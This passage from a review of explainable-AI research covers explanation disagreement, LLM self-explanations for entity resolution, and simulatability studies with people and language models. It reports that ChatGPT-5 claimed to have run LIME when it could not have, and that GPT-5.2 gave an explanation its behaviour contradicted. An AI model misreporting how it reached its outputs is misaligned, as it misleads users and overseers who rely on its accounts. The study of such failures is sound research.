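In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked how people resolve such conflicts. Twelve of the 14 respondents (86%) either used arbitrary personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method (seven people), or had no clear answer (five). The other two suggested measuring faithfulness. When shown conflicting explanations of a prediction about a criminal defendant, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned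 which explanation matched their intuition, which favours the more plausible explanation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This might spare users some confusion, but it changes the model they want to explain, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Which disagreements are errors?

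A disagreement reveals an error if the two explanations contradict each other about the same run of the model. Suppose a chatbot writes that deleting "good" would turn the film review positive, while occlusion shows the score rising only to −1. Running the model on "not a film" confirms that the score is still negative, so the chatbot's explanation is wrong. Two runs of the same sampling method that rank the words differently also reveal an error, because at least one of them is a poor estimate of the quantity both should measure.

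Occlusion and Shapley give "good" different signs without any such error, because they measure different things. More runs won't make them agree, so the user has to decide which calculation fits the question. The same is true of a heatmap that puts 0.83 of its weight on "not" and a counterfactual that changes "good".

It makes sense to test each explanation separately before comparing them. If the counterfactual flips the prediction and the scores match the changes they are meant to measure, a low overlap means that the prediction depends on several features in different ways. If either explanation fails its test, even a high overlap means little. Testing matters most for self-explanations, because no procedure guarantees that their scores measure anything.

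### A test on matching records

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested both kinds of explanation on the same predictions. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, one record might list a Nikon D850 with a "Full-frame CMOS" sensor and the other a Nikon D750 with a "CMOS" sensor. These are different cameras. An attribution should give high scores to "D850" and "D750", and a counterfactual could change "D850" to "D750".

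The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of its ten datasets were existing benchmarks with records of products, beers, restaurants and similar items. Because those might have been in the models' training data, the researchers also created records of made-up books and car parts, and a stress test called FakER in which each record has 105 text fields.

Each model gave its answer, a score for every feature and a counterfactual in one reply. The researchers tried three prompts:

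- a zero-shot prompt, which only describes the task and the two kinds of explanation
- a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for intermediate reasoning steps
- an in-context prompt, which adds ten worked examples, five of them matching pairs

They ran everything both at the level of whole attributes, such as the model name, and at the level of single tokens (here, words). For comparison, they used three post-hoc methods designed for this task. LEMON is a variant of LIME that produces attributions, MINUN searches for counterfactuals, and CERTA does both.

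Teofili and colleagues measure agreement between an attribution and a counterfactual in two ways. Feature attribution–counterfactual alignment, or FCA, is the share of the total score that belongs to the features the counterfactual changed. Top-k overlap, or TkO, is the share of the changed features that are among the $k$ highest-scoring ones:

$$\text{FCA}(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in\Delta(x)}s(j)}{\sum_{j\in F(x)}s(j)},\qquad \text{TkO}(x)=\frac{|\Delta(x)\cap\text{Top-}k(x)|}{|\Delta(x)|}.$$

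Here $F(x)$ is the set of all features, $\Delta(x)$ is the set that the counterfactual changed, and $s(j)$ is the score of feature $j$. With absolute Shapley values and $k=1$, the possible edits to the film review compare as follows:

| Words changed | FCA | TkO |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.83 | 1 |
| "good" | 0.17 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0.5 |

An edit that changes everything always has an FCA of 1, so a high value can mean that the counterfactual changes too much of the input. The formula for FCA also contains no absolute values, so with the signed Shapley values, the edit to "not" would have an FCA of 1.25 and the edit to "good" would have −0.25, neither of which makes sense as a share.

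### Self-explanations against post-hoc methods

To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded the model's F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false matches. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of F1 against the share of features removed. A lower score is better, because removing the features that matter should make F1 fall quickly. For counterfactuals, they measured the flip rate, which they call validity, by rerunning the model on the edited records.

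| Measure | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score, attributes | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness score, tokens | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Flip rate, attributes | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |
| Flip rate, tokens | comparable, but generally lower | 0.67–1 |

The hybrid methods are versions of ELLMER, which combines both approaches. Every difference between a self-explanation and a post-hoc method was statistically significant, but the size of the difference varied a lot. For faithfulness, the average difference ranged from 0.048 (ChatGPT-5 with chain-of-thought against LEMON) to 0.247 (Llama with the zero-shot prompt against CERTA).

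Prompts with worked examples usually produced the best self-explanations, but for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, chain-of-thought prompting already produced most of the improvement. For Claude, the choice of prompt made little difference in most comparisons.

Each model's self-explanations also disagreed across prompts. Teofili and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, where 0 means no relationship, to compare the attribute rankings that each model gave for the same pair under different prompts. The values were often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. A different prompt can change how the model reaches its answer, so each ranking could be right about its own run, although the disagreement looks like an error because the model, records and question are the same. Even if each ranking is right about its own run, conflicting rankings won't help a user who wants to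 know which attributes matter in general.

Agreement between attributions and counterfactuals was uneven in the self-explanations:

| Level | Average FCA | Average TkO |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.06–0.78 | 0.01–0.45 |
| Tokens | 0.03–0.25 | 0.00–0.05 |

These ranges cover all three models and all three prompts. The study's table and text conflict about which model had the highest agreement, so it is safer not to match the figures to model names. One model had an FCA of 0.72 to 0.78 on attributes but a TkO of only 0.32 to 0.37. This could happen if its counterfactuals changed many attributes at once, including a few high-scoring ones. Agreement on tokens is low partly because a random edit is less likely to fall among the top five words out of fifty than among the top three attributes out of six.

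Teofili and colleagues report much better agreement for post-hoc and hybrid methods on attributes, and lower agreement on tokens. But CERTA calculates its attributions and counterfactuals from the same altered records, so, as with LLM Analyzer, their agreement is not independent evidence.

Post-hoc methods were also inconsistent. When CERTA scored whole attributes and then single tokens, the two rankings had an average $\tau$ of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. These values are higher than most for self-explanations, but too low to treat the two levels as interchangeable.

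With two of the three prompts, Claude's faithfulness scores were about 0.47 worse when its prediction was wrong, while the post-hoc methods showed almost no difference. If self-explanations do get worse when the model is wrong, they are least reliable where users most need them. But the measure may exaggerate this gap. F1 starts at zero on pairs the model got wrong, and removing the feature that caused a mistake can correct the answer and raise F1. A faithful explanation of a mistake could therefore get a bad score.

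### Why CERTA always flips the prediction

CERTA had a flip rate of 1 on every dataset and with every model. This is a consequence of how it works:

1. CERTA starts with a pair of records, $u$ and $v$, and the model's answer, for example that they match.
2. It finds another record, $w$, for which the model gives the opposite answer when it compares $w$ with $v$.
3. It copies attribute values from $w$ into $u$, a few at a time, and runs the model after each change.
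4. It stops when the answer flips.

If CERTA copied every value, $u$ would become identical to $w$, and the model has already given the opposite answer for $w$. The search must therefore succeed eventually, as long as a suitable $w$ exists and the model always gives the same answer for the same pair. Any method that searches until the answer flips has a flip rate of 1 whenever it returns a result. A self-explanation is generated in one attempt, without testing, so comparing flip rates mainly shows the value of checking.

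None of the study's measures tests whether a counterfactual is minimal. Replacing most of a camera's record with that of a watch would flip a match and count as a success, but the user would learn very little from it, as with the enormous houses that o3 proposed when asked for a higher price.

CERTA also uses the words "necessity" and "sufficiency", but applies them to the flip instead of the original prediction. Its necessity score for an attribute is the share of flips in which that attribute changed. Its sufficiency score for a set of attributes is the share of changes to that set that caused a flip. In the film review, deleting "not" flips the label, deleting "good" doesn't, and replacing "good" with "bad" does. One of the two changes to "good" flips the label, so CERTA would give "good" a sufficiency score of one half for the flip, while Mothilal and colleagues would give it a necessity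 score of one half for the original label. Because the same fraction has different names in the two papers, anyone comparing their scores should check the formulas.

### Asking models how they calculated their scores

Teofili and colleagues also asked each model to describe how it had calculated its attribution scores and built its counterfactual. They collected 20 replies per model, half about books and half about car parts.

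Claude's replies consistently described a simple rule in which attributes that differ between the two records get positive scores, attributes that match get negative scores, and the size of each score depends on how useful the attribute normally is for telling items apart. The replies described this rule as similar to LIME but stated that Claude had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5's replies usually claimed that it had run LIME and included the formulas, though several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or as coming from a rule of thumb. Llama's replies named a different method from one record to the next, including word-embedding similarity, overlap in token frequency and alphabetical distance.

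ChatGPT-5 can't have run LIME, as it claimed, because LIME needs many separate runs of the model on altered inputs, and ChatGPT-5 wrote its scores in a single reply. Claude's account is more believable, but it is also a self-explanation, and being consistent doesn't make it faithful. The researchers could have tested it by checking whether matching attributes had negative scores and differing ones had positive scores, but they only analysed the replies qualitatively.

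Teofili and colleagues go further and call the failure to run a proper algorithm a root cause of unreliable self-explanations. This is plausible, but the probe doesn't establish it. By design, the original prompts let the model choose its method, and no experiment compared models that followed a procedure with models that didn't. A model could also produce faithful scores without being able to describe how it got them.

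Researchers doubted such scores before these models existed. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews and give every word a score between −1 and 1. ChatGPT wrote the scores before the label in one condition and after it in the other.

ChatGPT's attribution scores looked more like a person's guesses than measurements. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but when ChatGPT wrote the scores before the label, it used only 2.72 different values per sentence, typically round numbers such as 0.5, compared with 5.69 when it wrote them after. Huang and colleagues then supplied worked examples with less rounded scores, and ChatGPT tended to copy them. If "great" had a score of 0.825 in an example, it got 0.825 in the next review too. A word's real attribution score depends on the rest of the sentence,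 such as the "not" before "good" in "not a good film", so copied scores can't be measurements.

ChatGPT's word-importance scores for its own predictions did about as well as occlusion and LIME on tests of faithfulness. When ChatGPT gave the label before the explanation, the comprehensiveness score was 0.27 for both its self-explanations and LIME, and 0.20 for occlusion. The three methods still disagreed strongly about which words mattered.

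Equal results from such different explanations cast doubt on the tests. Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence stated in its reply, which was also a round number and often didn't change when they deleted a word. When the scores came first, occlusion gave exactly zero to 82.6% of the words. If most deletions have no visible effect, a deletion test can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. This may be why Huang and colleagues found no method clearly better than the others while Teofili and colleagues found a large gap, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

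### What a better explanation costs

A self-explanation needs no extra run of the model because it comes in the same reply as the prediction. In the study by Huang and colleagues, LIME needed an average of 183 altered inputs per sentence, which took about 20 minutes. The time depends on the speed and limits of a commercial service in 2023, but the number of runs doesn't.

However, asking a model to explain a prediction may change that prediction and lower accuracy. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label and its confidence, 88% when it also had to score the words afterwards and 85% when it scored them first. With 100 sentences, the smaller of these drops could be due to chance.

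ELLMER, the hybrid method by Teofili and colleagues, uses cheap self-explanations to shorten an expensive search:

1. The model explains its prediction three times, once with each prompt.
2. ELLMER takes the $k$ highest-scoring features from each reply and keeps the $k$ that appear most often. For attributes, $k$ is half of the total, and for tokens it is 5.
3. If the chosen features hold too little of the total score (the threshold is 0.5), ELLMER increases $k$, if necessary until it includes every feature.
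4. CERTA, LEMON or MINUN then searches as usual but may alter only the chosen features.

The saving comes from the last step, where an exhaustive search has $2^8=256$ combinations to try over eight attributes but only 16 over four. The final scores and counterfactuals come from running the model on altered records, so a made-up number in a self-explanation can misdirect the search but can't reach the user directly.

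ELLMER with CERTA produced explanations close in quality to those of the full search. Its faithfulness scores were within about 0.01 of CERTA's on average, and both methods flipped every prediction. Across all the experiments, however, the full post-hoc methods had a small but statistically significant advantage.

Teofili and colleagues give two different figures for ELLMER's saving. In the abstract, they report that it cuts the cost by up to a factor of ten. In the results section, they report that it needs 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. The abstract's figure is safer for planning, and the real saving will depend on how many features a record has and which search ELLMER shortens.

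The restriction also prevents ELLMER from finding counterfactuals that change only features the self-explanations leave out. If a model's self-explanations of the film review all named "good" and left out "not", ELLMER would search only for changes to "good". It would find "not a bad film", which is a real counterfactual, but would miss that deleting "not" also works. Combining three prompts helps if each one misses different features, but not if all three miss the same ones.

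It is also unclear how much the self-explanations contribute. Half of the attributes is a large share to keep, and a random half might often include enough of the right ones to flip a prediction. Teofili and colleagues don't report a test with randomly chosen attributes, which would show whether ELLMER benefits from the self-explanations or mostly from searching a smaller space.

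## Do combined explanations help people predict a model?

Someone who understands why a model labelled "not a good film" negative should be able to guess how it will label other reviews. The simulatability test measures this ability. Participants see some of a model's predictions and then predict its answers to new inputs. Researchers compare their accuracy with and without explanations, either between two groups or by having the same people do the task twice.

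The results depend heavily on which new inputs participants see. Suppose the explanation is the heatmap that scores "not" at −2.5 and "good" at +0.5, and participants must predict the label of "not a bad film". Most would probably follow the large negative score for "not" and answer negative, but the invented model's label is positive. If the explanation were the counterfactual "not a bad film", participants would get it right because the explanation contains the answer. A fair test therefore uses inputs whose labels the explanation doesn't reveal. It also needs plenty of cases that the model gets wrong, or participants can score well by ignoring the model and choosing the true answer.

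When people rate an explanation as clear or helpful, they report an impression that depends on how plausible the explanation seems. The user studies of CafGa, ELIA and LLM Analyzer relied on preferences, ratings and questions about the displays, so they don't show whether participants could predict the model better afterwards.

### Testing four explanations at once

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested feature attribution, similar examples and counterfactuals on people, both separately and together. The explained models were small neural networks, far simpler than current language models. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. There were five kinds of explanation:

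- LIME scored up to five features of the input.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same.
- Prototype showed the most similar of a set of stored cases, with the features that made it similar.
- Decision Boundary showed a counterfactual and the edits that lead to it.
- Composite showed all four together.

The counterfactuals came from sampling variations of the input, not from prompting a language model.

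The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was right on half of the inputs.

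Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost and how they rated the explanations on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Change, reviews | Rating, reviews | Change, incomes | Rating, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
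| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on the income task was statistically significant. On that task, the composite got the second-highest rating but improved accuracy by just 0.3 points, even though it included LIME.

Hase and Bansal also grouped the same responses by type of test. Prototype improved accuracy by a significant 9.5 points in the counterfactual test, where the explanation appeared beside the input, but not in the forward test, where participants had to remember it. The composite raised accuracy by 7.4 points in the counterfactual test and lowered it by 2.1 in the forward test, though neither change was significant. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned, and four explanations per example probably made that harder.

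These results are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from combining explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the composite on reviews runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15. The significant results are also weak evidence, since one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so some of the gains may come from seeing the same material twice.

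One example shows how several explanations can all leave out what people need to predict a model's output. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" makes the prediction positive, which didn't help because the new sentence lacks that word. LIME gave the changed words tiny scores. Decision Boundary offered a different edit that flipped the label, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", but participants couldn't easily tell whether the two edits were alike in the ways that affected the prediction. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct. A counterfactual shows that one particular edit flips the prediction, but it may not help people predict the effect of a different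 edit.

Participants' ratings didn't predict whether they would answer correctly. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A small relationship is still possible, but asking people which explanation they like is a poor substitute for testing them.

### What the chat systems measured

TalkToModel's user study collected both ratings and correct answers, but the answers weren't predictions about new inputs. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared the chat system with a point-and-click dashboard. Both explained a set of decision trees that predicts diabetes from a table of patient data. Health care workers and graduate students in machine learning answered five questions with each system.

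| Agreed that TalkToModel was better | Health care workers | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to use | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| More confident in answers | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| Faster | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| More likely to use in future | 73.3% | 53.8% |

The percentages for graduate students fit a group of only 13, in which 53.8% would be seven people.

Slack and colleagues report that participants were also more effective with TalkToModel than with the dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49. A user can answer this by looking up the attribution scores. A correct answer shows that the interface made the scores easy to find, but not that the scores were faithful or that the user could predict the model's output for another patient. Both systems offered explanations, so the study also can't show what the explanations contributed.

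In one InterroLang study, people rated how correct and helpful the system's replies were. In a separate study, people used its explanations to work out a label that the system had hidden. They did so more reliably after a dialogue with several explanations than after a single one. This result supports combining explanations, but participants were predicting the label of the same text that the explanations described. An explanation of why a tweet is offensive can reveal its label without helping anyone predict how the model would label another tweet.

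### Replacing the person with a language model

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model make the predictions instead. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) did this with yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and sycophancy. GPT-4 estimated the probability that each of two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, would answer yes. The questions had no agreed answer, so GPT-4 couldn't predict the models' answers just by knowing the correct ones.

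The questions came from templates with five blanks. The test questions used some phrases that never appeared in the training questions, so the predictor had to generalize. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions, chosen by cosine similarity, along with the explained model's answers. In the control condition, it received nothing else. In the other conditions, each of the ten questions also came with one of four explanations:

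- a counterfactual, which was the most similar training question whose probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2
- a rationale written by the explained model
- the 25 words or word parts with the highest attention scores
- the 25 with the highest integrated-gradients scores

Mills and colleagues measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the explained model's probability of "yes" is $y$ and the predictor's estimate is $\tilde{y}$, it is

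$$D=y\log\frac{y}{\tilde{y}}+(1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}.$$

A perfect estimate scores zero. Estimating 60% when the true probability is 80% scores about 0.09, which is close to the average error in every condition:

| Explanation added to the ten neighbours | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
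| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation reliably improved on the control. Counterfactuals clearly helped in one case, reducing the error for the 3B model from 0.19 to 0.15 on questions about sycophancy. Rationales looked worse than the control for the 7B model mainly because of one topic, situational awareness, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

The control condition already included similarity search, although Mills and colleagues don't describe it that way. The experiment therefore tested what attribution or a counterfactual adds for a predictor who can already see ten similar cases, and they added almost nothing. How much the similar cases helped depended on how the predictor used them. Copying the nearest neighbour's answer gave an error of 0.21 for the 3B model, worse than always guessing the average (0.15), and 0.16 for the 7B model, barely better than the average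 (0.17). GPT-4, given ten neighbours, did clearly better on both models than either copying the nearest neighbour or guessing the average.

GPT-4 may have been unable to use the explanations, so the researchers tested it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. Without an explanation, GPT-4's prediction error was 0.54. A vague but accurate description of the model reduced this to 0.30, and the model's actual weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 can clearly use a good explanation when its own intuition is no help, as with an arbitrary formula, but it is less clear whether it does so when its intuition already gives decent predictions.

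Ten people also answered a sample of the questions. As with GPT-4, no explanation clearly helped them overall, but rationales and attribution did help them on hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted better than they did on almost every task.

### Self-explanations of newer models

The most favourable evidence comes from models released in 2025. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned seven datasets into short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may leave a company. Each model answered yes or no and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in at most two features.

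The predictors always saw the first answer, but they saw the explanation in only one of two conditions. The researchers define the normalized simulatability gain as

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they correct a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.33.

Self-explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The normalized gain varied more by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations had no detectable benefit or made predictions less accurate.

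A model's explanation might help predict the model's behavior because the model has some access to its own workings, or because any sensible account of the task would help. To distinguish these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Explained models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
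| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those by an outside model, and the researchers see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. For a user, it matters more that the outside model's explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore information that another capable model could supply from the question and answer alone.

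This also makes the gain a misleading measure of faithfulness, although Mayne and colleagues use it as one. A fluent account of how doctors diagnose heart disease can improve predictions of a model's answers even if the model used a different rule that usually gives the same answers.

Some explanations misled the predictors. For the models in a published breakdown, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 6% to 15% of cases. In one such case, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between driving straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

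### People gained confidence but little accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is more informative about human users because Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question that required general knowledge, along with the answer from the model being explained. They then predicted that model's answer to an altered question, such as one with "some" in place of "all". They made each prediction first without the model's explanation and then with it.

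When language models acted as predictors, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one. These gains are hard to compare with people's because the language models could decline to answer if they had too little information. On one type of question, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, which is below chance, so part of its gain may come from attempting more answers.

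The 28 human participants' accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models, but people's confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, but not when the alteration concerned a condition they didn't mention. Explanations sometimes misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

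The language models were also poor stand-ins for people. Their yes-or-no predictions matched those of the participants only about 60% of the time.

### Do the results conflict?

The studies gave their predictors different starting information, so the same explanation had more to add in some than in others.

| Study | Predictor | Information without an explanation | Change in accuracy or error |
|---|---|---|---|
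| Hase and Bansal | people | 16 examples, or the original input and its prediction | unclear for most methods |
| Mills and colleagues | GPT-4, and some people | ten similar questions with answers | none reliable |
| Mayne and colleagues | five language models | one similar case with its answer | 4 to 11 points better |
| Hong and Roth | two language models | one related question with its answer | 15 to 31 points better |
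| Hong and Roth | people | one related question with its answer | 2 points better |

A predictor can already learn a good deal about a model's habits from ten similar questions with answers. With only one, it has much less information, and an explanation can supply what the other nine would have shown. The models also differ between the studies. The two in *ALMANACS* are small and old, and their rationales may have been poor. In the 2026 results, the smallest models also tended to write less useful explanations, though size made little difference above a modest level.

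The positive and negative findings can therefore both be right. Running the *ALMANACS* test on current models would show how much of the difference comes from better explanations and how much from the weaker baseline.

Another problem is that a language model can make good predictions without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the labels of several text classifiers. They balanced the texts so that a predictor that always chose the correct label would be right half the time. Yet a predictor that was given only the task and the names of the labels scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This required predicting at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which was presumably possible because the same texts were difficult for both models.

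LIME scores, rationales and descriptions of concepts inside the classifier added little to this. Three of the four predictors improved slightly, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge helped less. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier usually made its predictions worse.

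Hiding the names of the labels doesn't solve the problem. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", the best explanation is one that reveals Class 0 means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues included such an explanation as a baseline, and it beat every real concept-based method even though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

This shortcut weakens negative results more than positive ones. If GPT-4 relied on its own sense of how a model would answer, *ALMANACS* may have missed explanations that would help a more attentive reader. The shortcut doesn't account for the gains Mayne and colleagues found, since it was available in both of their conditions. But it is another reason to doubt that a language model's gain from explanations predicts a person's.

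None of these 2026 experiments compares attribution, similar examples and counterfactuals alone with a combination of all three. The closest test is the 2020 composite, which explained two small networks to a few dozen students. These studies don't show whether adding a second or third tool helps people predict a current language model.

### When people rely on a wrong answer

Explanations may make users more confident without making them better informed, which could worsen over-reliance (accepting a model's output when it is wrong). Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence*, using a fact-checking task with 208 people recruited online.

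Each participant judged eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, the model's certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

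| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. People still rated the explanations as more helpful than the restated verdict, so ratings alone would have made the explanations look successful.

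Participants who saw an explanation were also much less likely to open all the documents, perhaps because they treated it as a summary. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but readers may miss a sentence that contradicts the verdict if the explanation leaves it out. Some participants did notice errors in the model's logic by comparing the explanation with the documents.

Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is available, which fits their results. They also suggest that access to evidence lets people assess a model critically, but testing that would require a group without the documents, and all three groups had them. Participants also used the documents far more than people usually follow links in a chatbot's answer, probably because the documents were in the same window and the task was to judge the verdict.

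The documents in this study help a reader decide whether a claim about windmills is true, whereas the nearest neighbours in a similarity search show how the model treated similar texts. A user deciding whether to accept an answer may need the document more than any explanation of the model.
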